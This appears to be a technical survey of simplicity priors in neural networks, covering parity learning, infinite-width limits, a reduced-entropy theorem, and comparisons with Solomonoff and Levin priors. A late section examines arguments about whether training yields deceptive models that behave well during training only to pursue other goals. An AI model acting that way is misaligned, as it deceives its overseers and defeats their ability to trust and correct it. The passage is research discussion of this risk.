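Mingard illustrates the same effect with parity on four bits. A learner that picks the shortest DNF that fits the first four rows of the truth table gets 33 percent of the other rows right. Given the first eight rows, it gets none of the others right. However, the smallest circuit that fits those eight rows makes the same mistakes, because the first input is 0 in all of them.

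### Networks with ordinary weights

Mingard repeated the training experiments with ordinary ReLU networks of the same width, using continuous weights and stochastic gradient descent. The results were similar for all three families of targets. The one significant difference was that the continuous networks learned parities of many inputs more easily than the discrete networks did.

He attributes this to a slightly weaker bias towards simple functions. Another possible reason is that parity is less complex for a network whose hidden units can compute something other than an AND. Seven-bit parity requires 64 units when each must be an AND, but the formula given earlier computes it with seven ReLU units. *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) proves that N hidden ReLU units are enough for every parity of up to N bits. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities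 with Neural Networks* (2025) gives a similar construction with one more unit than the parity has inputs, and shows that the weights can be modest in size.

The link between DNF length and minimum weight norm fails for the same reason. The seven-unit network and the 64-unit DNF network compute exactly the same outputs. Rescaling each hidden unit to make its weights as small as possible without changing the output gives a sum of squared weights and offsets of about 114 for the seven-unit network and 484 for the DNF network. A penalty on squared weights would therefore favour the seven-unit network.

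However, training does not always find the smallest network. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) describes ReLU networks with six and with four hidden units that compute the parity of three input bits, and reports that training did not produce the four-unit solution in its experiments.

The correspondence with DNF is stronger for *read-once* DNFs, formulas that use each input at most once. Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022), in *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs*, trained a restricted ("convex") type of network with continuous weights on these formulas. Many such networks fit the training data without resembling the formula, but gradient methods converged to compact solutions whose hidden units aligned with its terms.

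They partly explained this by studying how to fit the data with the smallest possible weight norm. Earlier results connect the solutions of this problem to *gradient flow*, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Bronstein and colleagues proved that a network that merely memorises the training examples fails the conditions for a minimum-norm solution, so gradient flow cannot converge to it. The networks with the smallest norm overall are exactly those whose units match the terms of the DNF. Small weights are therefore linked to short formulas in continuous networks, as they are in the discrete ones, but only for a narrow class of targets. Parity is far outside this class because every input appears in all 64 terms of its DNF.

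## What is proved about very wide networks

Theorists often let the number of hidden units in each layer go to infinity because averages over the units then become exact, which makes the network easier to analyse. But there are several infinite-width limits, which differ in how the output scales with width. In one, most parities take exponentially many examples to learn. In another, polynomially many examples are provably enough to learn any function that a small network can compute.

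### Two ways to scale the output

A network with one hidden layer of N units has the output

f(x) = N^(−γ) · Σ a_i φ(w_i · x + b_i),

where the sum runs over the units, φ is the activation function, w_i and b_i are the input weights and offset of unit i, and a_i is its output weight. Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, use the exponent γ to move between two standard choices. With γ = 1/2, a random network's outputs have the same typical size at any width. This choice leads to the *kernel regime*. With γ = 1, the output is an average over the units, and a random network's outputs shrink towards zero as it widens. This is the *mean-field regime*.

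Suppose, for example, that every hidden unit outputs 1 on every input, the output weights are standard normal, and the target is the constant function 1. With γ = 1/2, the output has a standard normal distribution at any width, and the probability that it is within 0.1 of the target is about 5 percent. With γ = 1 and 1,000 units, the output's standard deviation is 0.03, and that probability is about 10^−178. Each additional 1,000 units divides it by about 10^176.

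To raise the output of the 1,000-unit network by 1, the average output weight has to rise by 0.03 in the kernel regime and by 1 in the mean-field regime. As the network widens, the change per unit in the kernel regime shrinks towards zero, so the hidden layers stay at their random initialisation and only the combination of their outputs depends on the labels. In the mean-field regime, the typical unit still has to change by a fixed amount, and the hidden layers adapt.

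Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, describe this adaptation with a formula. In the mean-field scaling, the probability that a random network's outputs on a fixed list of inputs are close to the vector h is about e^(−N·I(h)), where

I(h) = minimum over K of [ ½ hᵀK⁻¹h + J(K) ].

K is a matrix that records how similarly the last hidden layer responds to each pair of inputs. J(K) measures how unlikely random hidden layers are to have that matrix, and it is zero for the K that very wide random networks nearly always have. The other term measures how unlikely hidden layers with that matrix are to produce the outputs h. (In the toy example, K is 1 and J is 0. The nearest acceptable output is 0.9, so the other term is 0.9²/2, or 0.405 per unit.) The kernel regime keeps K at its typical value. In the mean-field regime, the posterior can favour an unusual K if it makes fitting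 the labels likely enough to offset its own improbability. Papagiannouli and colleagues proved that, unless the labels are all zero, the posterior always selects a K different from the typical one.

Real networks, which have finite width, can also adapt. Göring and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 512 hidden units on the parity of a few of the input bits, using noisy gradient descent that approximately samples from the posterior. The networks learned nothing about the parity until the training set reached a critical size, between 100 and 1,000 examples, and then learned it abruptly. The kernel limit predicts gradual improvement instead. Only a few hidden units became strongly aligned with the target.

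A similar division holds for gradient descent. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, studied a family of ways to scale the weights and learning rate with width. They proved that if training is stable and changes the network at all, then in the infinite-width limit either the hidden layers adapt or training reduces to a kernel method, but not both. The default scaling in common software gives a kernel method, because it keeps training stable in very wide networks only if the learning rate shrinks with width.

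The choice of γ doesn't affect most of the probabilities P(f) measured in experiments, because they depend only on the sign of the output, and dividing the output by a positive number doesn't change its sign. With a fixed training set, guess and check on signs behaves as in the kernel regime when the network is very wide. A roughly constant share of random networks has the right signs, so fitting the data doesn't force the hidden layers to change. The mean-field results require a learner that brings the output close to particular numbers, such as 0 and 1.

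### Why fixed features make parity expensive

Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, gives a short proof that kernel methods need a great many examples to learn parities. If −1 stands for a bit that is on and 1 for a bit that is off, the parity of a set of bits is their product. There are 2^d parities of d bits, one for each subset, and any two are orthogonal, meaning their product averages to zero over all inputs.

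A kernel method trained on n examples returns a weighted sum of n functions, one for each training input. The labels affect only the weights in this sum. The method is therefore choosing from a space of at most n dimensions, which was fixed before it saw any labels. The parities form a complete set of 2^d perpendicular directions, and an n-dimensional space can capture at most a fraction n/2^d of their squared length on average. So the mean squared error, averaged over all parities, is at least

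1 − n/2^d.

Predicting 0 everywhere gives an error of 1. With seven bits and 64 training rows, no kernel method can get the average error below 0.5.

The same argument works for the parities of exactly k bits, with 2^d replaced by the number of ways to choose k bits from d. For ten bits from 20, that number is 184,756, and getting the error on all of these parities down to 0.1 takes at least 166,000 examples, about 16 percent of all possible inputs.

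This bound is for a class of targets as a whole, so a kernel built for one known parity could still learn it from a single example. But the kernel of a fully connected random network treats all input bits alike. If the examples are drawn at random, its expected error is the same for every ten-bit parity, so the bound applies to each of them. The bound does not cover the parity of all 20 bits, since there is only one such function. Networks whose hidden layers adapt can do better than any fixed set of features, at least in special cases. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020) proved that gradient descent learns parities of small subsets under specially chosen input distributions, on which no polynomial-size linear model can approximate them.

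The theorem of Vaintrob and Hänni grew partly out of doubts about the kernel limit. A 2024 LessWrong comment, *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff*, argued that a very wide network in this limit learns Boolean functions by fitting a weighted sum of XORs, and that this is "quite unlike" learning with a prior over circuits. It suggested that this may be because the hidden layers can't learn intermediate variables, whereas a circuit passes results from gate to gate. It listed deriving a circuit prior from a network's prior as an open problem. Hänni later presented such a result, for certain scalings of the prior, in a talk on joint work with Vaintrob, *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*. The full paper followed in June 2026.

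### Reduced entropy and the theorem

Vaintrob and Hänni study fully connected networks in the mean-field regime, with d input bits and normally distributed weights. Let y be the target, and let L be the mean squared difference between the network's output and y over all 2^d inputs. The *reduced entropy* of y at accuracy ε is

s(y, ε) = limit as N → ∞ of −(1/N) · ln Pr(L ≤ ε),

where Pr is the probability under random weights. (If the values don't settle down, the definition takes their upper limit.) A network of large width N thus fits the target with probability of about e^(−N·s). In the toy example the reduced entropy is 0.405 nats per unit, a nat being about 1.44 bits.

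The theorem relates this measure of improbability to the size of the smallest network that computes the target. It concerns families of targets, with one target for each d, and it calls a quantity polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of d. (For d = 100, d³ is a million and 2^d is about 10^30.) For networks of any fixed depth, these four statements are equivalent:

- An infinitely wide network learns the target from polynomially many random examples.
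- A network of polynomial width learns it from polynomially many random examples.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes it to small error.
- Its reduced entropy is polynomial.

"Learns" here means sampling from a softened posterior, which multiplies each weight setting's prior probability by e^(−N·β·training error) and rescales the results. The constant β sets how much the data count. The penalty for departing from the prior grows in proportion to N, so without the factor N in the exponent, the data would have no influence in a very wide network.

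The counting argument for narrow teachers can't prove this because it requires a number of examples proportional to −ln P(f), which here is N·s and goes to infinity with the width. Vaintrob and Hänni instead show that whatever a very wide network learns is close to a function that a small network computes. They can then count the small networks, whose number doesn't depend on N.

### Cloning a small network

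One half of the proof shows that a target has low reduced entropy if a small network computes it. Two hidden units are enough for the XOR of two bits x₁ and x₂, each −1 or 1. Let φ clip its input to the range from −1 to 1, and take

f = ½ [ φ(x₁ + x₂ + 1) − φ(x₁ + x₂ − 1) ].

| x₁ + x₂ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree. A network with 2,000 hidden units can do the same with 1,000 copies of each unit, because the output is an average:

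(1/2,000) · [ 1,000 φ(x₁ + x₂ + 1) − 1,000 φ(x₁ + x₂ − 1) ] = f.

The copies needn't be exact. Each unit has two input weights, an offset and an output weight. If all four are within 0.1 of their targets in every unit, the output is always on the right side of ½ and the mean squared error is below 0.1. Under the theorem's prior, a unit's four numbers are all this close to their targets with probability about e^(−12.4), or four in a million. For N units the probability is e^(−12.4N), so XOR has a reduced entropy of at most 12.4 nats at accuracy 0.1, however wide the network.

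In networks with more than one hidden layer, a unit in a later layer has N incoming weights, and the chance that random weights would all match specified values shrinks as N grows. But copies of the same unit have nearly the same output, so only the sum of the weights from each group of copies matters. Suppose a unit in the small network has a weight of 3 from a unit in the previous layer, and the wide network has 1,000 copies of that earlier unit. With the theorem's scaling, the weights from those copies have to sum to about 95. They average only 0.095 each, while their random spread is about 1, so individually they still look random. A sum of 95 is three standard deviations from zero, which is unlikely but not prohibitively so.

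If the small network has W units per layer, cloning it fixes at most about d + W numbers for each unit of the wide network and leaves the other weights random. The random weights amplify small differences between the copies at every layer, so a deeper network needs tighter tolerances. Even so, Vaintrob and Hänni prove that the reduced entropy is at most polynomial in W and d.

This also shows that the wide network can fit its training data. If a small network has error ε and cloning it takes s nats per unit, the average training error under the softened posterior is at most about ε + s/β. For XOR, setting β to 124 adds no more than 0.1 to the error. The other half of the proof is needed to show that the network is also right on new inputs.

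### Compressing a wide network

The other half starts from an infinitely wide network that has learned a target of low reduced entropy, and constructs a small network with nearly the same output on every input. With one hidden layer, keeping a random sample of the units would be enough. If every unit's contribution lies between −1 and 1, the average over 10,000 sampled units is typically within 0.01 of the average over all units.

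With more layers, each retained unit receives input from infinitely many units in the previous layer, through weights that depend on the training data. Vaintrob and Hänni handle this by separating the part of a unit's response that the data have shaped from the part that is still essentially random.

A unit's response to all possible inputs is a list of 2^d numbers, which can be split into components along perpendicular directions. A direction's strength is how much a random unit's response would vary along it, given the previous layer. The strengths sum to at most 1 because the activation function is bounded, so at most 100 directions can have a strength of 0.01 or more, even if there are a million directions. The strong directions are called *active* and the others *lazy*.

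The construction keeps polynomially many units from each layer of the wide network. It gives each unit new input weights that reproduce its response along the active directions, and adds random weights newly drawn from the prior for the lazy directions. The lazy directions are individually weak, but many of them together can make up a large part of a unit's response. Because the activation function is nonlinear, leaving them out would change the unit's average output.

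Replacing the learned lazy part with fresh noise is safe because the data affect it so little. For a cutoff λ between active and lazy directions, the replacement changes a unit's average output on any one input by at most

c · √λ,

where c measures how strongly the data push the unit along lazy directions. If c is 5 and λ is 0.0001, the change is at most 0.05, and there are at most 10,000 active directions to reproduce. Low reduced entropy guarantees that c is at most polynomial, because it limits how far the posterior can move a typical unit from the prior.

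The small network closely matches the wide one on all 2^d inputs. As the number of units kept grows, the chance of a large sampling error on any one input falls exponentially, so covering every input takes only about d times as many units. Only a limited number of essentially different networks of polynomial size exist, so polynomially many examples are enough to make training error close to true error for all of them. Since the wide network is close to one of these on every input, its true error must also be close to its training error.

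The theorem also has a converse, which says that if learning succeeds, a small network for the target exists. A network about n units wide can memorise any n examples, and by the cloning argument, fitting them takes at most polynomially many nats per unit. The posterior is therefore not very far from the prior. If most posterior networks are accurate on all inputs, they can't have been too rare under the prior, so the reduced entropy is polynomial. Compression then produces the small network.

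### From small networks to small circuits

A single clipped unit can compute the AND or the OR of any number of bits. For the AND of k bits written as −1 and 1, the unit computes φ(sum of the bits − k + 1), which equals 1 if every bit is 1 and −1 otherwise. A circuit of fixed depth can therefore be turned into a network of fixed depth whose width is roughly the number of gates. If the number of gates is polynomial in d, so is the reduced entropy, and the wide network learns the function from polynomially many examples.

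The theorem covers few functions unless its gates can take many inputs. A depth-3 circuit of two-input gates can depend on only eight bits, so the parity of d bits needs a depth that grows with d. AND and OR gates with any number of inputs are still not enough, since a result from the 1980s shows that computing parity at any fixed depth takes more than polynomially many of them. But one hidden layer of ReLU units can compute parity, as in the earlier formula, and clipped units also work. For an even number of bits, the two-unit XOR network extends to d units with offsets d − 1, d − 3, and so on down to −(d − 1), and output weights that alternate between d/2 and −d/2. The theorem therefore covers parity, and in the mean-field regime Bayesian learning needs only polynomially many examples to learn it.

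A reader of the post about Hänni's talk noted that the XOR of 1,000 bits has a circuit of roughly 2,000 gates at depth 10 (with XOR gates, 999 are enough), and asked whether the result implied that a network with tens of layers, each thousands of units wide, could learn it. One reply in the discussion of *A circuit prior in NN-bayes* was "yes for bayesian learning, no for gradient descent". Another mentioned that Hänni had a construction of depth two, which matters because the theorem's bounds get much worse with depth.

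Even with one hidden layer, cloning the 1,000-unit network described above takes about 800,000 nats per unit, mostly because its weights and offsets are far larger than random ones would be. A network that takes fewer nats to clone may exist, but a polynomial bound on that number does not guarantee that it is small enough to be practical.

The discussion also covered an easier version of the task, in which the network must output every intermediate XOR in a binary tree. For four bits, these are the XORs of the first pair, the second pair and all four bits. According to the reply, kernel methods still provably need exponential time or exponentially many examples for this version, while ordinary training works in practice.

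### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem is about sampling from a posterior, and Vaintrob and Hänni don't claim that gradient descent finds such a sample. It evidently doesn't for parity, since *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* notes that standard methods fail on the parity of all the bits even for moderately large d. The theorem also limits only the number of examples needed, not the amount of computation, so it doesn't show that anyone could draw the sample in a reasonable time.

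The activation function must be bounded, which excludes the ordinary ReLU but allows one capped at some value. The inputs must be bits drawn uniformly at random, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs or text. It also compares only infinite width with polynomial width. Covering widths in between, such as 2^d, requires controlling random fluctuations, which Vaintrob and Hänni leave to a companion paper.

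Depth is a more serious restriction, because the exponents in the bounds grow in proportion to the number of layers. If each layer contributed a factor of W³, for instance, a target that needs a width of W = 100 would have a bound of 10^12 for two layers and 10^60 for ten. The theorem still holds for ten layers, but it would guarantee nothing useful about a network that anyone could train.

The equivalence is also too coarse to show that the smallest circuit is favoured. Suppose that reduced entropy is at most the cube of the smallest possible width, and that the smallest width is at most the cube of the reduced entropy. A target that needs a width of 100 could then have a reduced entropy anywhere between about 5 and a million, and one that needs a width of 1,000 could have any value between 10 and a billion. The target that needs the larger width could therefore be the more probable one.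 At a width of 1,000, a gap of a single nat per unit makes one target about 10^434 times as likely as the other.

Vaintrob and Hänni use the connection to circuits to motivate reduced entropy but don't state it as a theorem, partly because their constructions don't preserve depth. They prove a separation, as d grows, between targets that have polynomial-size networks of a given depth and targets that don't. For any fixed number of bits, such as seven, the theorem doesn't constrain which functions are more probable, so it is compatible with random networks computing the AND of all the bits far more often than their parity.

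## How the prior differs from priors over programs

The LessWrong question about "minimal circuit" priors also covered how they compare with the Solomonoff and Levin priors over programs. The main difference is running time. A short program can run longer than the age of the universe, whereas a feedforward network performs the same number of operations whatever its weights are.

### Program length and running time

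The *Solomonoff prior*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, comes from running random programs. Take a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and feed it coin flips. If every program marks its own end, a particular program p of |p| bits comes up with probability 2^−|p|. The prior probability of a string x is the total for all the programs that print it:

m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that print x.

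A truth table is a string, so this also gives a prior over Boolean functions. A program's weight does not depend on its running time, so a 100-bit program adds 2^−100 to the sum whether it finishes in a second or in a billion years. This makes the prior impossible to compute, because no general method can determine whether a program that is still running will ever print x.

Leonid Levin proposed a measure of complexity that charges for time:

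Kt(x) = minimum of |p| + log₂ t, over programs p that print x in t steps.

Under Kt, doubling a program's running time counts the same as adding one bit to its length. A 100-bit program that takes a million steps scores about 120 bits, and one that takes 2^1,000 steps scores 1,100. A prior based on this measure gives x a weight of 2^−Kt(x).

A function with a small circuit always has a fairly short program, which lists the gates and evaluates them on each input, but some functions with short programs need large circuits.

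### A short program that needs a huge circuit

The truth table of a function of 40 bits has about 1.1 × 10^12 rows. A program could go through these tables in numerical order, compare each one with every circuit of up to 5 billion gates, and print the first table that none of those circuits matches on at least 90 percent of its rows.

Such a table must exist. The counting method used for seven bits gives about 2^(3.2 × 10^11) circuits of that size. Each matches at least 90 percent of the entries in about 2^(5.2 × 10^11) tables, so together they can match at most 2^(8.4 × 10^11) of the 2^(1.1 × 10^12) tables that closely.

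The code for this search would fit on a page, or in perhaps 10,000 bits. The Solomonoff prior therefore gives the function a probability of at least 2^−10,000, far more than the 2^(−1.1 × 10^12) it has under a uniform distribution. But the program must rule out all the circuits before it can accept a table, so its complexity under Levin's measure is at least 3.2 × 10^11 bits, about 30 percent of the number needed to store the whole table.

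A feedforward network cannot run the search. With 8-bit weights and signals, each multiplication and addition takes roughly 500 gates, so a fully connected network with fewer than about 10 million weights is itself a circuit of under 5 billion gates. That is too small to compute the function or even get 90 percent of the rows right, so the network's P(f) is exactly zero.

Larger networks might compute it, but the program being short doesn't help them. Suppose we define a similar table for every number of inputs d, with a limit on gates that grows exponentially in d. The program hardly gets longer as d grows, since only the value of d changes. But no network of polynomial size comes close to computing these functions, so by Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem their reduced entropy grows faster than any polynomial in d. A very wide network of fixed depth therefore has a vanishingly small chance of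 fitting them.

Program length becomes a more natural measure of complexity when a network can run for longer by reusing its weights. Recurrent networks do this at every step, and transformers do it when they write out intermediate text and read it back. A few weights can then control a long computation, as a short program does.

### Half of the coding theorem

The exponential upper bound on P(f) that Valle Pérez and colleagues used descends from a result about the Solomonoff prior. Levin's *coding theorem* (1974) relates the probability of a string to K(x), the length of its shortest program:

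2^(−K(x)) ≤ m(x) ≤ c · 2^(−K(x)),

where the constant c does not depend on x. The inequality on the left is immediate, because the shortest program alone contributes 2^−K(x) to the sum. The one on the right rests on a version of the code-word argument behind the bound on P(f).

Only the right-hand inequality carries over to networks. The left-hand inequality requires a computer that can run any program, and a particular architecture may not be able to do that. A perceptron, for example, cannot compute parity, although parity has a very short program.

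A small volume of weight settings is therefore not evidence that a function is complex. Even if a function with a small volume needs nearly every weight to be right, it may have a description that is shorter than a list of the weights and has nothing to do with the network. Parity, for example, is extremely improbable in the DNF network but has a small circuit.

A better reply is that each architecture has its own notion of a simple function. One such notion, DNF length, can be defined without reference to P(f) and then tested. On this view, networks still have a simplicity bias, but they do not all share the one in Solomonoff's prior.

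### Weight settings as programs

AI researcher Lucius Bushnaq has tried to connect the two priors more closely. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, an online discussion with Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob, he proposed that weight settings play the role of programs. He starts from the redundancy argument, in which unused weights can vary freely, like the unused bits after a short program.

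By the redundancy argument, a network of fixed size can still favour functions that need only a few of its weights. This answers part of an objection raised in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). One participant argued that priors over programs and circuits are irrelevant to deep learning, because it doesn't search over programs or circuits of varying length. It adjusts the weights of an arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed. The participant is right about running time, since every function a given feedforward network computes takes the same time, and a prior that rewards speed therefore can't favour one over another.

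Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, turned the analogy into a bound on prediction error. A learner starts with a uniform prior over weight settings. It sees inputs one at a time, predicts each label, learns the true label and updates by Bayes' rule. Its loss on a prediction is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true label. Let w* be any weight setting, and let C(w*, ε) be −log₂ of the share of the prior's volume in which the network's log-probabilities match those of w* to within ε on every possible input. Then, after N predictions, the expected losses satisfy

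total loss of the learner ≤ total loss of w* + C(w*, ε) + Nε.

The proof uses the fact that the learner's probability for the whole sequence of labels is an average of the probabilities given by all weight settings. The settings near w* make up a fraction 2^−C of the volume, and each gives the sequence at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* does. The other settings can only add to the average. Taking −log₂ of the average gives the bound.

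For example, suppose that 100 weights matter and that C is 1,000 bits when ε is 0.01. Over 10,000 predictions, the learner loses at most 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 bits more than w*. Over a million predictions, the same ε gives a bound of 11,000 bits. Requiring ten times the precision in each of the 100 weights lowers this bound to 2,332 bits, because C rises by 332 bits while Nε falls from 10,000 to 1,000.

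The Solomonoff prior satisfies a bound of the same form, with program length in place of C. Neither bound assumes that the inputs come from a fixed distribution, so both still hold if a learner classifies animals photographed outdoors and then animals photographed indoors. But they limit the total loss, not when it occurs. The learner might do well on the outdoor photographs and then incur most of the 1,100 bits of loss that the bound allows on the first indoor ones. The bounds also assume that the learner keeps receiving correct labels, which a deployed network usually doesn't.

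The two priors could differ greatly despite their similar form, since C could be huge for a function with a short program. Bushnaq therefore states two conjectures. One is that a learner with a prior over programs predicts about as well as any network, apart from a penalty for describing the architecture. He thinks something like this is true because a universal computer with enough time and memory can simulate a network.

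The other conjecture is that a network with a uniform prior over weights predicts about as well as any program that a computer with limited time and memory can run, apart from the overhead of simulating that computer. Bushnaq expects this to be false for most architectures. His definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and he doubts that random polynomials behave much like random programs.

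The conjecture might hold for recurrent networks, or for transformers that write out intermediate text, since both can simulate a computer. Bushnaq tried to prove it for these transformers but got stuck on the spare neurons. A large negative offset switches off a spare ReLU neuron and lets its other weights take almost any value, but the offset itself is no longer free, and the other weights must stay small enough not to overwhelm it. In the comments on *From SLT to AIT*, he explains that the proof needs the weights of spare neurons to be completely free. Otherwise, the bound multiplies the program's length by a factor greater than one. If the factor were two, the guarantee for a 1,000-bit program would be only as good as the one the conjecture promises for a 2,000-bit program.

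### How fast the low-loss volume shrinks

To use a bound of this kind, one needs to know how much of the weight space fits the data to a given accuracy. *Singular learning theory*, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, studies how this volume shrinks as the accuracy requirement becomes stricter. Let V(ε) be the share of the prior's volume in which the average loss, beyond what is unavoidable, is below ε. For small ε,

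−log V(ε) ≈ λ · log(1/ε),

where λ is the *learning coefficient*. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly.

Suppose a model has one weight w, between −1 and 1, and its loss is w². The loss is below ε for a fraction √ε of the interval, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is instead the sum of the squares of d such weights, λ is d/2, which is half the number of weights that affect the loss.

Networks are less regular than programs. Consider a network with one input and one hidden unit that outputs w₁w₂x. If the target is zero, the loss is proportional to (w₁w₂)², so it is zero whenever either weight is zero, whatever the value of the other. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the loss is below one in a million in 0.8 percent of the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1. For a loss of w₁² + w₂², the figure is 0.00008 percent, 10,000 times smaller. The product has λ = 1/2 and the sum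 has λ = 1, although both have two weights. The redundancy argument therefore also applies to continuous weights.

Many standard theorems in statistics assume that different parameters give different predictions and that every small change in a parameter has a measurable effect. The mathematician Daniel Murfet explains in episode 31 of the podcast AXRP (2024) that these assumptions fail for neural networks. One theorem that therefore doesn't apply is that the posterior approaches a normal distribution around the best parameters as data accumulate.

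The learning coefficient, λ, determines how much extra loss a Bayesian learner incurs because it is uncertain about the weights. With N training examples, the best choice of ε is about 1/N, and the total extra loss is about λ · log₂ N bits. For a million examples, that is about 2,000 bits if λ is 100 and 20,000 if λ is 1,000. If two regions of weight space fit the data equally well, the one with the smaller λ will eventually have the higher posterior probability.

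However, λ is not a count of gates. If the loss grows as w⁴ instead of w², then λ is 1/4 instead of 1/2, because the network tolerates larger errors in that weight. A larger circuit whose weights need little precision can therefore have a smaller λ than a compact one whose weights need a lot. V(ε) is also based on average loss over the training distribution, while Bushnaq's C requires agreement on every possible input, which leaves a smaller volume.

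*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, an essay on LessWrong, questions whether the theory explains generalisation at all. The theory's formula gives the advantage of a small λ, but it doesn't show that the functions people want networks to learn have a small λ, which is what matters most for the minimal-circuit claim.

### The missing steps

In a comment on the discussion with Bushnaq, Hänni set out what a proper link between networks and simple circuits would require. His standard of comparison is a learner that assumes a random circuit produced all the labels, with simpler circuits more likely, and conditions on the labels it has seen. He prefers circuits to programs here because networks already resemble circuits, and because a function can have a short program without having a small circuit. Several steps are missing:

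- One has to show that drawing circuits uniformly, up to some maximum size, has much the same effect as favouring simple circuits explicitly.
- One has to get from random weights in a particular architecture to something like uniformly drawn circuits.
- The argument has to depend on details of the architecture and the prior. Hänni expects most choices to generalise badly, so an argument that covered all of them would prove something false.
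- One has to check that conditioning a network's prior on data gives good generalisation in the first place. Hänni said that he lacked good evidence either way.

Seven-bit parity illustrates the first step. Suppose someone draws a circuit uniformly from all those with 100 two-input gates, added one at a time, with the last gate as the output. The circuit computes parity if the first five gates and the last one are right, whatever the other 94 are. Specifying the first five takes about 46 bits and the last about 16, so parity has a probability of at least 2^−62, compared with 2^−128 if all functions were equally likely.

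In circuits of a million gates, the last gate has many more possible inputs and takes 43 bits to specify, so the guarantee falls to about 2^−89. Hänni suspected the correspondence might hold only up to some maximum size. Neither this calculation nor the weight-counting bound shows whether functions with large circuits are correspondingly rare.

Vaintrob and Hänni's later theorem relates the prior directly to the size of the smallest network, without using uniformly drawn circuits. The relation holds only up to polynomial factors and only for networks of fixed depth.

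### Does the resemblance justify the prior?

Mingard and colleagues noted that their networks are qualitatively similar to Solomonoff's method, since both allow every hypothesis and strongly prefer simple ones. They suggested that formal results on the optimality of Solomonoff's method might be worth exploring. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg argues against this in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026). He calls their experimental finding interesting and possibly significant, but denies that the connection with Solomonoff's method explains why such a prior should work.

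The predictions of Solomonoff's method eventually become right on any sequence that a program can generate. Sterkenburg points out that this is because the method gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, not because it gives more weight to simple ones. If the true hypothesis has weight w, the method's total extra loss is at most −log₂ w bits. This is finite for any choice of weights, as long as none is zero.

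Every learner that a computer can run fails on some simple targets. Hilary Putnam proved this in 1963 with an argument that is easy to apply to a network. Suppose we show a network the rows of a truth table one at a time, retrain it after each row, and always set the next label to the opposite of its prediction. The network gets every row wrong, even though a short program can print the whole table using only the training code and a loop. We therefore cannot justify a network by appealing to a method that succeeds on all simple targets.

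What counts as simple also depends on the choice of universal computer. Changing the computer changes program lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, so any particular string is simple for some choice of computer. Sterkenburg adds that every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length. In that sense every predictor has a simplicity bias, and a claim that networks have one is informative only if it specifies the measure.

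One possible reply is that the weights a prior assigns to functions matter a great deal when data are limited. After 1,000 examples, an extra loss of 50 bits is tolerable but a loss of a trillion bits is not, even though both are finite. This is a reason to care which functions a prior favours, but it doesn't show that Solomonoff's prior favours the right ones.

Sterkenburg's criticism mostly doesn't affect the experimental case for the minimal-circuit account. The guess-and-check guarantee requires only that the target have a high P(f), and the experiments that weakened the prior measured its effect on error directly, so neither relies on Solomonoff's method being optimal. But neither shows that the targets people care about generally have high prior probability, and Sterkenburg is right that we have to study the data to establish this.

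### Arguments about deceptive models

Some AI safety researchers have used these priors to ask whether training would produce a deceptive model, one that behaves well during training only because this serves some other goal. Christiano's question about daemons in *Open question* is an early example. If the smallest circuit for a task could never contain a daemon, searching for small circuits would be a way to avoid daemons.

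The natural way to prove that minimal circuits contain no daemons would be to show that removing a daemon always gives a smaller circuit. Christiano noticed that this fails if the daemon is obfuscated, because no efficient procedure could then find the smaller circuit. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Evan Hubinger argued that the smallest circuit can be deceptive under certain assumptions. Suppose that the fastest way to solve some range of tasks is to run a learning algorithm, and that this algorithm produces a deceptive policy on one of them. Then there is a task whose smallest circuit is deceptive, because the circuit does the learning internally.

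Both arguments concern the single smallest circuit, not the sampling prior. Later arguments use simplicity more loosely. One, for example, is that a deceptive model needs a shorter description because almost any goal would lead it to behave well in training. In a long report on AI scheming, Joe Carlsmith complains that these arguments are often vague about what simplicity means and how SGD selects for it. He notes that Hubinger uses it to mean the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm.

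Belrose and Pope criticise the related argument that deceptive models are likely because so many different goals would produce one. They hold that such counting provides no evidence, and compare it to arguing that networks must overfit because most functions that fit the training data generalise badly. The comparison shows that one cannot count functions or goals as if they were equally likely. If training behaves like random sampling, the probability of each kind of model depends on the volume of weight settings that produce it.

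Nobody knows how to measure those volumes. Scherlis and Belrose's method covers only the neighbourhood of one trained network. An argument from code length has to assume that shorter programs occupy larger volumes, which is unproved even for architectures that can simulate a computer. An argument from circuit size needs a similar assumption. In a fixed feedforward network, a deceptive model would take no longer to run than an honest one.

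## Whether training acts like random sampling

Researchers train networks with SGD, not by drawing random weights until some fit the data, so the sampling prior can explain how trained networks generalise only if SGD selects functions with roughly their posterior probabilities. In the largest comparison of individual functions, SGD came close to doing this. But in tests with a few dozen training examples, SGD found networks that generalised much better than randomly drawn ones, and researchers disagree about how long that advantage lasts as the training set grows.

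### Comparing the two distributions

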